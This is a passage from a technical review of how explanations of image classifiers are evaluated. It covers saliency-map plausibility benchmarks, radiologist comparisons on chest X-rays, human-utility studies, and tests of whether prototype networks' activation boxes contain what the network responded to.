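Some of the figures are hard to explain. On everyday objects, Grad-CAM has an average overlap of 0.50 but a hit rate of only 0.22. That overlap means at least half of the highlighted area lies inside the object on average, so a highlighted pixel picked at random would hit the object at least half the time, yet the most salient pixel did so much less often. The commentary doesn't always match the tables either. Zhang and colleagues write that Grad-CAM tends to do better than the other methods on the two medical datasets, but its overlap is the lowest of the six methods on both datasets, for both networks.

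They also scored the attention maps of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. On five of the eight datasets, these maps overlapped with the masks more than any of the six methods did on ResNet-18. However, these maps are class-agnostic, so high overlap may only mean that the network attends to the main object, whatever label it predicts.

### PASTA

PASTA is a much larger attempt to collect ratings. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) took 250 images from each of four datasets, which cover indoor scenes; objects with labelled parts; cats, dogs and cars; and monuments. They applied 20 explanation techniques to seven classifiers. Most of the techniques produce saliency maps, and the rest list concepts such as "wheel" or "pointed arch" with a weight for each.

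Five people answered six questions about each explanation on a five-point scale. In the first four, they judged whether the explanation matched how they would explain the label, whether it could be trusted, whether it was easy to understand, and whether a wide range of people would understand it. In the last two, they rated how much the explanation changed after a light or heavy alteration of the image. This produced 633,000 ratings of about 21,100 explanations.

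The paper's extended version, first posted in 2024, describes the raters in an appendix. There were only 24, all based in India and aged 19 to 37, and the researchers trained them and met them weekly. The totals work out to more than 26,000 ratings per person, although the appendix also says each person's task was to annotate 147 explanations. The dataset therefore covers many explanations but relies on few raters, and the researchers acknowledge that such a limited pool could introduce biases.

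The main findings were:

- Raters preferred saliency maps to lists of concepts on five of the six questions.
- They found explanations easier to understand (3.46 out of 5 on average) than to agree with (2.83).
- The network mattered as much as the technique. FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers, scored 3.50 for agreement on ResNet-50 but 2.28 on a vision transformer.

Raters in PASTA gave almost identical answers to the first two questions. FullGrad on ResNet-50, for example, scored 3.50 for agreement with the rater's own explanation and 3.49 for trust. This makes sense because raters can't see inside the network and can judge little except whether the explanation looks right. A high trust rating is therefore more evidence that an explanation is plausible, but no additional evidence that anyone should trust it. The ratings had almost no correlation with removal-based measures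 of faithfulness.

Ratings don't simply measure agreement with a mask, either. Fifteen of the raters drew boxes around the parts of the image they would have used themselves. The ratings showed no clear relationship with the amount of saliency inside these boxes, but some relationship with the total saliency and the amount outside the boxes. People may like a broad, smooth highlight for reasons that have little to do with where it falls.

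Kazmierczak and colleagues then trained a model, the PASTA-score, to predict the ratings. A pretrained vision-language model converts the picture of the explanation, or the list of concepts, into a vector, and a small network turns this vector and the predicted label into a rating. The test set used images and techniques that were not in the training set, so the model had to generalise to both.

| Agreement with the majority rating (quadratic weighted kappa) | Best version of the PASTA-score | One human rater |
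| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches my own explanation | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Can be trusted | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Easy to understand | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Understandable to many people | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Change after a light alteration | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Change after a heavy alteration | 0.19 | 0.80 |

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, with larger penalties for larger disagreements. The comparison somewhat overstates the human raters' agreement, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority, but the gap is still wide. Kazmierczak and colleagues describe the score as a reliable substitute for human feedback, which seems too generous for the first two questions and much too generous for the rest. They also report that it ranks three saliency methods consistently with an earlier benchmark, but it puts Grad-CAM narrowly ahead of RISE, while the earlier benchmark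 put RISE clearly ahead.

One of their experiments illustrates the risk of optimising for ratings. The researchers changed RISE to weight its random masks by the PASTA-score instead of the class score. For one picture of a room, the predicted rating rose from 4.13 to 4.32, while a measure of faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033. The new map added some highlighted areas and dropped others. The researchers warn that an explanation optimised only for human preference neglects what the model did.

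### Chest X-rays and radiologists

Medicine has some of the most careful plausibility tests, because radiologists can both draw the reference masks and provide a human score for comparison. In a 2022 study, Saporta and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on ten conditions commonly diagnosed from chest X-rays. All the methods were worse than radiologists at locating the findings, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. The researchers concluded that saliency maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions, as Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*. Researchers still use the study's masks, known as CheXlocalize, to test newer designs such as *MedicalPatchNet*, a network that classifies an X-ray patch by patch.

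In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues reported that the gap persisted for a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They trained both on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there and on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. For 520 of the Stanford findings, separate radiologists had also marked the most representative point, so the study could score these radiologists as well as the maps on the pointing game.

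| Who or what chose the point | Hit rate |
| --- | --- |
| Radiologists | 0.888 |
| Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 | 0.575 |
| Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 | 0.381 |

The radiologists' score is a more realistic target than 1, since experts don't fully agree on where a finding is.

Hit rates varied widely between findings, which the averages don't show. DenseNet-121's hit rate was 0.964 for enlarged hearts at the training hospital but 0.053 for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi. An enlarged heart takes up much of the picture, while thickened lining is often a thin strip at the edge of the lung. Grad-CAM's map for this network started as a 10 × 10 grid, which is probably too coarse to locate such a strip accurately.

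### Why a low score is ambiguous

A low plausibility score may mean that the explanation is unfaithful or that the model uses evidence people don't expect. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object to mask-based tests for this reason. These tests assume that classifiers rely on the same features as people, but research on shortcuts has shown that classifiers often don't.

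In the pancreas dataset in Saliency-Bench, the 281 scans with tumours come from one public collection and the 80 normal scans from another. A network might tell the two groups apart by differences in how the hospitals made or processed the scans, without using the tumour. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture of sources could bias the dataset. The overlap with the tumour masks was between 0.05 and 0.13 for all six methods on both convolutional networks. That could mean that the maps are poor, that they correctly show the network using other parts of the scan, or that tumours are small. The overlap score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

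A map may also miss the mask because the network missed the finding, even if the map is faithful to the network. In the Stanford images, Grad-CAM's peak on DenseNet-121 fell inside the mask for 54% of all marked findings, but for 69% of those the network had flagged. Plausibility scores are therefore easier to interpret when researchers report them separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

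For the vision transformer, the hit rate instead fell from 37% for all marked findings to 15% for those the model had flagged. The map is a likelier cause here, because Grad-CAM's enrichment correlated only weakly (0.08 to 0.22) with that of LIME and SHAP, which agreed fairly well with each other (0.51 to 0.62). This doesn't prove that Grad-CAM was wrong, since two methods can share a mistake, but Chapagai and colleagues considered it sufficient reason to treat LIME and SHAP as the reference methods for that network.

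A tester has to change the model's input to find out whether the model relies on the region a map highlights. If a map highlights the edge of a scan rather than the tumour, the tester can alter the edge and see whether the prediction changes, as in the skin-cancer study.

### Plausible explanations and useful ones

An explanation can convince people without helping them do anything. Colin and colleagues measure usefulness by whether people can predict the model's answers better after seeing its explanations. In their experiment:

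1. A participant studied five images, each with the model's prediction and a saliency map.
2. The participant then predicted the model's answers for seven new images, without any maps.
3. They repeated both steps twice, so that they saw 15 training images in all.
4. Other participants did the same without maps, or with control maps that ignored the model.

Hiding the maps during the test matters because participants could otherwise get the answer from a map without learning how the model works. The researchers recruited 1,150 people online, and about 240 in each of three scenarios passed their checks. In the first scenario, a biased classifier used the background, such as snow or grass, to distinguish huskies from wolves. In the second, a network distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes that an ImageNet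 network often confused.

The utility score is the accuracy of participants who saw maps divided by the accuracy of those who did not, combined across the three sessions. A score of 1 means that the maps made no difference.

| Maps shown | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control, ignoring the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
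| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Input×Gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves. By the last session, participants who had seen its maps predicted the classifier's answers 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those who had seen none. A map that highlights snow would score badly against a mask of the animal, and many people would find snow a strange reason for the answer "wolf". Such a map is useful because it is surprising, so a benchmark that rewarded only plausibility would penalise the maps from which people learned most about this classifier.

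No method helped significantly with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that saliency maps show where the evidence is but not what it is. Learning that a network relies on a fox's ears doesn't help a viewer much if both species have similar ears and the map doesn't show which property of the ears matters. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Scores on the deletion test didn't predict usefulness.

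Other studies from before 2025 were mostly discouraging too. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that maps helped people notice some of the features a network responded to, but barely helped them predict its output on new images. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, concluded that other kinds of explanation usually helped people more than saliency maps did.

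Doctors may care more about knowing when a classifier is wrong than about predicting its output. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a map's plausibility, measured as enrichment in the chest area, could help with this. More than half of the findings that DenseNet-121 flagged at the training hospital were false alarms. They calculated the probability that a correct flag had a higher enrichment than a false one, where 0.5 is chance. At the training hospital, it was 0.48 for DenseNet-121 and 0.52 for the vision transformer. The models' own confidence did better, at 0.65 and 0.66 respectively.

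In Hanoi, enrichment carried some information about DenseNet-121's errors, with a score of 0.62, but confidence did better at 0.69. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags reduced the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50%. At the training hospital, selecting by enrichment slightly increased the share of false alarms, from 64% to 65%. Chapagai and colleagues point out that a confident false alarm also rests on strong evidence, and this evidence is usually in the chest, just as it is for a correct finding. They didn't test radiologists, who might notice details in a map that a single number for the whole chest can't capture.

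## Does a prototype network's activation box contain what the network responded to?

An activation box implies that the pixels inside it produced the prototype's similarity score. A reference mask can't show whether this is true, because the box can cover a bird's head while the score partly depends on the branch below it. Sacha and colleagues' benchmark, presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, tests this by altering only the pixels outside the box and checking whether the prototype's response changes.

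They define spatial misalignment as the largest change in the similarity map that such an alteration could cause:

Δ = max ‖s(x) − s(x̄)‖

Here s(x) is the prototype's similarity map for image x, and x̄ can be any image that matches x inside the highlighted region. If Δ is zero, nothing outside the region affects the map. Nobody can try every possible x̄, so the benchmark searches for one that changes the map.

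### Attacking the pixels outside the box

The test works as follows:

1. Pass a test image through the network and find the prototype with the highest similarity anywhere in the image.
2. Enlarge that prototype's similarity map to the size of the image, and draw the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel above the 90th percentile.
3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel outside the rectangle would affect the prototype's highest similarity. Shift each of those pixels by up to 0.01 in the direction that lowers it.
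4. Repeat step 3 until there have been 40 shifts, never letting a pixel move more than 0.4 from its original value.
5. Compute the similarity map and box for the altered image, and compare them with the originals.

Steps 3 and 4 are a standard attack on neural networks called projected gradient descent. "Projected" means that the method pulls back any pixel that moves past the limit. With these settings no pixel can pass the limit of 0.4, because 40 shifts of 0.01 add up to exactly that. How visible the change is depends on the scale of the pixel values. If 0 is black and 1 is white, 0.4 is a large change. On the standardised values that ImageNet networks usually receive, it is only about 9% of the range from black to white.

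Sacha and colleagues chose an attack because it lets them control which pixels change, and by how much, without altering the image too heavily. Blanking out the surroundings would be simpler, but it would cause the same distribution shift that affects removal tests. With an attack, however, a low score doesn't prove alignment, because a longer or better search might succeed where 40 steps failed.

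The size of the box also affects the scores. The attack changes only pixels outside the box, so a box around the whole image would get perfect scores. ProtoPNet's own software draws its box around the top 5% of pixels, while the benchmark uses the top 10%. In a 224 × 224 image, the benchmark's box covers at least 5,000 pixels, compared with at least 2,500 for ProtoPNet's. The larger box leaves less of the image to attack, so the benchmark is probably more lenient than a test of the boxes that ProtoPNet's users see.

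### PLC, PAC, PRC and AC

The benchmark reports four measures, each averaged over the test images. Zero is ideal for all of them.

| Measure | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Location change (PLC) | 1 − (area in both the old and new boxes) / (area in either box) |
| Activation change (PAC) | (old highest similarity − new highest similarity) / old highest similarity |
| Rank change (PRC) | How many more prototypes from other classes score above this one after the attack than before |
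| Accuracy change (AC) | Accuracy on the original images minus accuracy on the altered ones |

Suppose the original box is a square 100 pixels wide, and the new one is the same size but 50 pixels further to the right. They share 50 × 100 = 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so PLC is 1 − 5,000/15,000 = 0.67. If the prototype's highest similarity falls from 4 to 1, PAC is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. Published tables usually give both as percentages, here 67% and 75%.

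The test always picks the most active prototype, so no other prototype scores above it at the start. PRC therefore simplifies to the number of prototypes from other classes that later score above it.

### Results for four networks in 2024

Sacha and colleagues tested four designs on CUB-200-2011, the dataset of 200 bird species that most prototype networks use. All four used a ResNet-34 backbone, a medium-sized convolutional network that turns the image into a feature map. TesNet measures similarity by projecting the image's feature vectors onto the prototypes, not by the distance between them. ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. The results are averages over three training runs.

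| Network | PLC | PAC | PRC | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |

So the boxes did not contain everything that the networks responded to. The attack lowered ProtoPNet's strongest match by almost a quarter without changing any pixel inside the box. The box moved less dramatically, with a PLC of 24.0, which is what a 100-pixel square would get for a shift of about 14 pixels. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, even though the attack targets a single prototype rather than the predicted species.

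The four measures differ on which network is worst. ProtoPNet has the highest PAC, ProtoPool's boxes move the most, and ProtoTree loses the most accuracy. ProtoTree can have a low PAC despite its 12-point drop in accuracy because PAC depends on how a network converts distance into similarity. ProtoPNet uses log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), and ProtoTree uses e^(−d²). Suppose the attack increases the squared distance d² between the prototype and the closest part of the image from 0.1 to 0.2. ProtoPNet's similarity falls by 25%, from 2.40 to 1.79, while ProtoTree's falls by only 10%, from 0.90 to 0.82. The same change in distance therefore gives ProtoPNet a much higher PAC.

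PRC avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, but it depends on the number of prototypes. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) lists 2,000 prototypes for ProtoPNet and TesNet on this dataset, and 202 for ProtoPool and ProtoTree. A PRC of about 13 therefore means that fewer than 1% of ProtoPNet's prototypes moved above the original one in the ranking, compared with about 6% of ProtoTree's. By this measure, ProtoTree is much less stable than ProtoPNet, which is consistent with ProtoTree's larger loss of accuracy.

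TesNet did best on PLC, PAC and PRC. To find out why, Sacha and colleagues retrained it without the loss terms that keep its prototypes apart. Its PAC improved slightly, from 3.4 to 1.6 with both terms removed, so those terms weren't the reason. The researchers suggest that TesNet's similarity function is responsible. If so, part of the PAC advantage could come from the function's scale, but the low PRC suggests that TesNet's matches really are harder to disturb.

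The backbone also had a large effect. With VGG16 instead of ResNet-34, ProtoPNet's PAC fell from 23.7 to 7.0 and its PRC from 13.5 to 1.2. The researchers attribute this to VGG16's smaller receptive field, which is plausible, though the two backbones also differ in other ways. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, ProtoPNet with ResNet-34 had a PLC of 35.3 and a PAC of 28.4, both worse than on birds.

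### Training a network to ignore the surroundings

Sacha and colleagues also propose two changes to training. One is an alignment loss. The network processes each training image twice, once intact and once with everything outside a prototype's highlighted region blanked out. The prototype is a random one from the correct class. If s and s̄ are its two similarity maps, the loss is

L = ‖s − s̄‖₂

and training adds this to the usual loss, multiplied by a weight λ. A prototype that relies on the blanked-out surroundings produces two different maps and incurs a penalty. The extra pass makes training about 40% slower.

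The other change, masking augmentation, adds almost no computation. In half of the training images, the software covers one to six random rectangles with grey or noise, or adds noise to the existing pixels. Each rectangle is 10% to 50% of the image's width and height. The network has to learn prototypes that still work when other parts of the bird are masked.

The table gives the results for ProtoPNet on birds, with λ = 10 where the alignment loss applies.

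| Training | PLC | PAC | PRC | Accuracy after attack | Drop in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 68.2% | 8.2 |
| Alignment loss only | 18.3 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 66.5% | 6.8 |
| Masking augmentation only | 16.7 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 77.0% | 1.6 |
| Both | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 74.0% | 2.5 |

The combination gave the best-aligned boxes and left accuracy on intact images almost unchanged (76.5%). Masking augmentation alone produced most of the improvement in rank and accuracy, and it raised accuracy on intact images to 78.6%. It may be enough for anyone who cares more about stable predictions than stable boxes.

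On the car photographs, however, masking augmentation alone barely changed PAC, which was 28.3 against 28.4 for standard training. The alignment loss alone cut PAC to 1.7, but the attack still lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and PRC rose from 6.4 to 8.4. A low PAC therefore doesn't guarantee stable decisions. The network's similarity scores changed far less under attack, yet its decisions were as easy to disturb as before. Perhaps the loss had mainly trained the network to produce similarity scores that vary less. Only the two changes together reduced both PAC, to 1.3, and the accuracy drop, to 1.4 points.

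The remedy also helped TesNet and ProtoTree. Masking augmentation alone brought TesNet's PLC to 9.0 and its PAC to 0.1. ProtoTree's best version had a PLC of 20.7 and a PAC of 1.7, and its accuracy fell by 4.9 points under attack instead of 12.1.

With both changes, ProtoPool improved only slightly, with its PLC falling from 31.8 to 30.0 and its PAC from 11.2 to 8.4. Sacha and colleagues connect this with ProtoPool's "focal similarity", which subtracts the average of the similarity map from its peak. The designers intended this to favour prototypes that respond to one small area. But it also makes the score depend on the whole image, because anything that raises similarity elsewhere raises the average and lowers the score. If that is the cause, training can't remove the problem entirely, because the dependence is part of the formula.

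### Transformers and frozen backbones

*Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) introduces ProtoViT, which matched or beat ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and ProtoTree on this benchmark. The paper includes the test because vision transformers seem likely to do badly on it. Once attention has mixed the patches, the features at one position may no longer describe the patch at that position. The paper doesn't claim that ProtoViT is immune to this misalignment.

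In February 2026, Janusz and colleagues published results for ProtoViT, InfoDisent and two versions of their own ProtoQuant. ProtoQuant keeps a pretrained backbone frozen and learns only a set of prototypes and the weights that connect them to classes.

| Model | Backbone | PLC | PAC | PRC | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny (convolutional) | 11.72 | 6.80 | 0.34 | 87.92% | 86.19% |
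| ProtoQuant | DeiT-Small (transformer) | 20.30 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 85.21% | 84.86% |
| ProtoViT | Transformer | 21.68 | 2.92 | 1.28 | 85.40% | 82.80% |
| InfoDisent | Transformer | 0.37 | 0.11 | 13.66 | 83.66% | 67.21% |

Their table also reprints the 2024 results for the four older networks, but its ProtoTree row mistakenly repeats ProtoPNet's figures for everything except PLC. The correct figures, from the 2024 table, are a PAC of 6.5, a PRC of 12.7, and a fall in accuracy from 82.5% to 70.4%.

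ProtoQuant's predictions were the most stable, and its transformer version lost only 0.35 points of accuracy. It is unclear how much of this stability comes from ProtoQuant's design, because the older networks all used ResNet-34, and changing only the backbone had already brought ProtoPNet's PAC down to 7.0, about the same as ProtoQuant's 6.80 with ConvNeXt-Tiny. A fair comparison would run ProtoPNet and ProtoQuant on the same backbone. Janusz and colleagues attribute some of the stability to the frozen backbone, which they think filters out background noise.

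ProtoQuant also measures similarity differently, by turning each location's similarities to all prototypes into probabilities that add up to 1. If an attack makes a location less similar to every prototype by the same amount, neither the probabilities nor PAC change. ProtoQuant's PAC of 0.07 therefore isn't directly comparable with ProtoPNet's 23.7.

The transformer version's boxes still moved roughly as much as ProtoViT's. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate ways of drawing the region rather than to the network. They may be right, but the problem remains for users because they see the drawn region.

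InfoDisent's results are the strangest. Its boxes and similarity scores hardly changed, yet more than 13 prototypes overtook the original one and accuracy fell by over 16 points. This could happen if many prototypes have nearly equal scores, because a tiny drop would then change their order. Its PLC and PAC may instead be fractions rather than percentages. If so, they would be 37% and 11%, which would fit the other two measures much better. Janusz and colleagues treat the PLC as a genuine outlier and suggest that the way InfoDisent separates its features may explain it. Until someone repeats the test, it seems unwise to cite InfoDisent as the best-aligned model.

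### Tracing the score back to the pixels

If the box is in the wrong place, a better drawing method might correct it without retraining the network. ProtoPNet's method only enlarges the 7 × 7 similarity map, so it would draw the same picture for any network that produced the same map.

*This looks more like that* (2021) proposes Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which uses layer-wise relevance propagation to trace a prototype's similarity score, rather than a class score, back to the pixels. The resulting map depends on the network's weights and architecture and is much more detailed than an enlarged grid.

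Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested whether such maps find the pixels that matter. They compared PRP with the usual enlarged map and with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image; they multiplied this average by the pixel values. Their deletion test tracks the prototype's similarity at the location where it was highest, instead of the class score. The test stops once 2% of the image, or about 1,000 pixels, has been deleted, to limit the distribution shift.

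The next table gives the average share of the similarity that remained during the test, for regions in test images. Lower is better.

| Network and dataset | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad | PRP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet (VGG19), birds | 74% | 68% | 70% |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), birds | 71% | 66% | 61% |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cars | 88% | 71% | 68% |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50), birds | 95% | 82% | 65% |
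| ProtoTree (ResNet-50), cars | 91% | 84% | 71% |

The enlarged map performed worst in every comparison. It was nearly useless for ProtoTree on birds, where masking its highest-ranked pixels reduced the similarity by only 5%. The gaps were smaller for ProtoPNet on birds, probably because Xu-Darme and colleagues had cropped those photographs around the bird, so even a badly placed region would often cover something relevant.

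Poor visualizations can also make a network look worse than it is. For the bird photographs, Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a region as background if less than 5% of its pixels lay on the bird. With enlarged maps, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of its matched regions in test images seemed to show background. A user would conclude that the network identified birds largely by branches and sky. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5%.

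Apparent background bias can be real. For ProtoPNet with VGG19, PRP still placed 10% of the prototypes and 16.6% of the test regions on the background. An enlarged map can also hide a real bias. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite the original work on PRP for cases in which ProtoPNet's visualizations concealed its reliance on an irrelevant artefact.

The same study indicates how much of the image a prototype uses. The researchers masked progressively more pixels in the order given by PRP. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, prototype similarity fell below a fifth of its original value before 2% of the image was masked. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet with VGG19, the same drop took about 7%. So a few thousand pixels account for most of the score, even when the receptive field covers the whole image, and those pixels are not always inside the box.

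### QuanProto's test with mild noise

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) has since tested PRP using QuanProto, a software library with 22 measures for prototype networks. One group of measures adapts the misalignment benchmark, with three main differences. QuanProto draws the box around the top 5% of a PRP map rather than of an enlarged similarity map. It adds mild random noise (standard deviation 0.05) outside the box, whereas the original benchmark uses an attack. It also averages over the five most active prototypes in each image instead of testing only the top one.

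QuanProto also reuses the names PLC and PAC for different quantities, so its figures are easy to confuse with those from 2024. The table shows which names correspond and gives the results on bird photographs. PIP-Net is a prototype network that has no explicit prototype vectors and takes its similarity maps directly from the backbone's feature map.

| What changed | Name in the 2024 benchmark | Name in QuanProto | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
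| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position of the drawn box (%) | PLC | VLC | 42.8 | 44.9 | 43.5 |
| Highest similarity (%) | PAC | PSC | 3.7 | 44.0 | 0.03 |
| Position of the peak, in steps on the feature map | None | PLC | 0.24 | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| Values across the whole similarity map (%) | None | PAC | 4.8 | 10.2 | 0.6 |

PIP-Net's results are the most informative. The noise changed its highest similarity by 0.03% and almost never moved the peak, so the network was still responding to the same place. Yet the drawn box changed by 43.5%, about as much as for the other networks, so the change must come almost entirely from the drawing method. Schlinge and colleagues likewise conclude that noise in irrelevant pixels affects PRP. The rectangle may exaggerate this effect, because PRP's highest values can be scattered, and a single stray pixel can stretch the smallest rectangle around them.

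For ProtoPNet, the random noise raised or lowered the highest similarity by 3.7% on average, while the 2024 attack lowered it by 23.7%. The two studies used different models and boxes, but one would expect a gap in this direction. Ordinary noise outside the box has little effect on ProtoPNet's matches, and finding changes with a larger effect takes a deliberate search.

ProtoPool shows the opposite pattern, with a change of 44.0% under mild noise and 11.2% under attack. Schlinge and colleagues found that the feature vectors in their ProtoPool models were hardly distinguishable, which would make the similarity maps almost flat. The score is the difference between a map's peak and its average, so an almost flat map scores close to zero, and even a small absolute change is large in relative terms. The result probably reflects those particular models more than ProtoPool in general, and the standard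 deviation across training runs was also high, at 11.1.

Their models were also less accurate than the originals, scoring roughly 5 to 10 points below the published figures on birds. They attribute this partly to using fewer features per location for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, and a coarser feature map for PIP-Net (7 × 7 instead of 28 × 28). Their evidence that PIP-Net is stable under noise therefore comes from a modified version of the network. Janusz and colleagues use PIP-Net as their example of an unstable network, and show an image in which a local change to an irrelevant area replaces its most active prototypes. Both findings could be correct, since a network can ignore faint noise and still react to a larger change.

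### Limiting what each location can see

A drawing method can only estimate which pixels mattered. Carmichael and colleagues designed PixPNet, a prototype network whose highlighted region is guaranteed to contain every pixel that could have affected the match. They calculate the exact receptive field of each location in the feature map, and PixPNet highlights the whole receptive field of the location that best matches the prototype. An attack on pixels outside that region therefore could not lower the prototype's highest similarity.

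The guarantee is useless if the region is the entire image. Carmichael and colleagues report that in most earlier prototype networks, every location's receptive field covered 100% of the image. The smallest average coverage they found was about 70%, for ProtoPNet with VGG19. They therefore take the feature map from an earlier layer of the backbone, where receptive fields are smaller. The drawback is that fewer layers are then available to compute useful features.

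| Backbone and layer | Average receptive field (share of image) | Accuracy on birds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% |
| VGG16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt, third block | 100% | 81.8% |

Carmichael and colleagues write that PixPNet is the only prototype network that truly localises to object parts, and that it does so without sacrificing accuracy. Their results don't support both claims for the same version. The most accurate version has a receptive field that covers the whole image. The version with VGG13 highlights an area equivalent to a square about 70 pixels wide, which could plausibly be a bird's head, but its accuracy is 75.3%, which is 6.5 points lower. That is still respectable, because the researchers didn't crop the images around the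 bird and most earlier work did.

They also compared their regions with enlarged maps and PRP in a version of the insertion test, which starts from random noise and measures the share of pixels needed to restore the prototype's original similarity. For VGG16 cut at the fourth pooling layer, this took 7% of the pixels with the receptive-field map and 36% with the enlarged map. For an early layer of ResNet-18, it took 4% with the receptive-field map, 25% with PRP and 97% with the enlarged map.

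All three methods did badly with a later layer of ResNet-50, where the average receptive field was about 70% of the image. The receptive-field map needed 73% of the pixels, the enlarged map 98% and PRP 100%. So PRP's clear advantage over enlarged maps in Xu-Darme and colleagues' deletion test doesn't hold for every network and test.

Many of the highlighted pixels in a receptive field, especially near its edges, may have contributed almost nothing. PixPNet's region reliably contains what the network responded to, but it doesn't show which part mattered. The approach also requires a suitable backbone, and Janusz and colleagues don't list PixPNet among the prototype networks that work with any backbone or scale to ImageNet.

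## Do prototypes match the parts that people would match?

A prototype explanation shows the region inside an activation box beside a training patch, which implies that the two look alike. But the network compares feature vectors, so a person may see no resemblance between the pictures, or may see one that has little to do with the match score. This can happen even if the box contains every pixel that influenced the match.

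### When feature distance and appearance disagree

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argued that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when a person would see them as similar. They tested both directions of this condition on the usual dataset of 200 bird species.

One experiment used JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller and leaves faint artefacts that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed all the training images for a random half of the species. A similar difference between species could arise by accident when a dataset combines photographs from several sources. After training ProtoPNets on the altered training set, the team tested them on images of the compressed species, with and without the compression.

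The compressed and uncompressed versions look almost identical to a person, but in the paper's examples, the similarity to the most active prototype dropped sharply without the compression. The order of the top prototypes also changed, so the scores hadn't all shrunk by the same factor. Over the whole test set, accuracy with ResNet-34 was 82.1% when the test images had the same compression as the training images, and 46.1% when they had none.

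The compression was a shortcut, like the coloured patches in the skin-lesion images, because a compressed photograph could belong to only 100 of the 200 species. A viewer would see a wing beside a similar wing, with no sign that the compression artefacts had contributed to the score. Even a perfectly placed box can't show their effect, because the artefacts are inside it. Compressing training images at random, regardless of species, brought the two accuracies to within two percentage points of each other, although the similarity scores still shifted somewhat.

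The other experiment made the network match patches that look nothing alike. Hoffmann and colleagues chose a prototype that the network had matched to a sensible place, such as a bird's head, and searched for faint noise that would move the match elsewhere when added to the image. The noise could change no pixel by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In one example, the network then matched a head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had given the head. They repeated the search on 200 correctly classified images, trying the five most active prototypes in each. With ResNet-34, at least one match moved in 93.0% of the images.

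Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, cut this to 27.0%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79.6% to 58.8%. Most neural networks are vulnerable to noise designed to fool them, so we can learn little about everyday photographs from this experiment. The JPEG result is more worrying because it doesn't require an attacker.

Newer networks can have the same problem. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes in bird-recognising versions of ProtoViT with the closest matches from photographs of cars. After some further training, the best version could match a bird's eye to a headlight and still classify the bird correctly. Its accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 87.2% for the original.

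This manipulation shows that high accuracy is no evidence that a network's prototypes make sense to people. Because it was deliberate, it doesn't show that ordinary prototypes are meaningless. Baniecki and Biecek also warn that viewers can find a reason for almost any pairing, such as black wings with black car doors.

### Consistency, stability and purity

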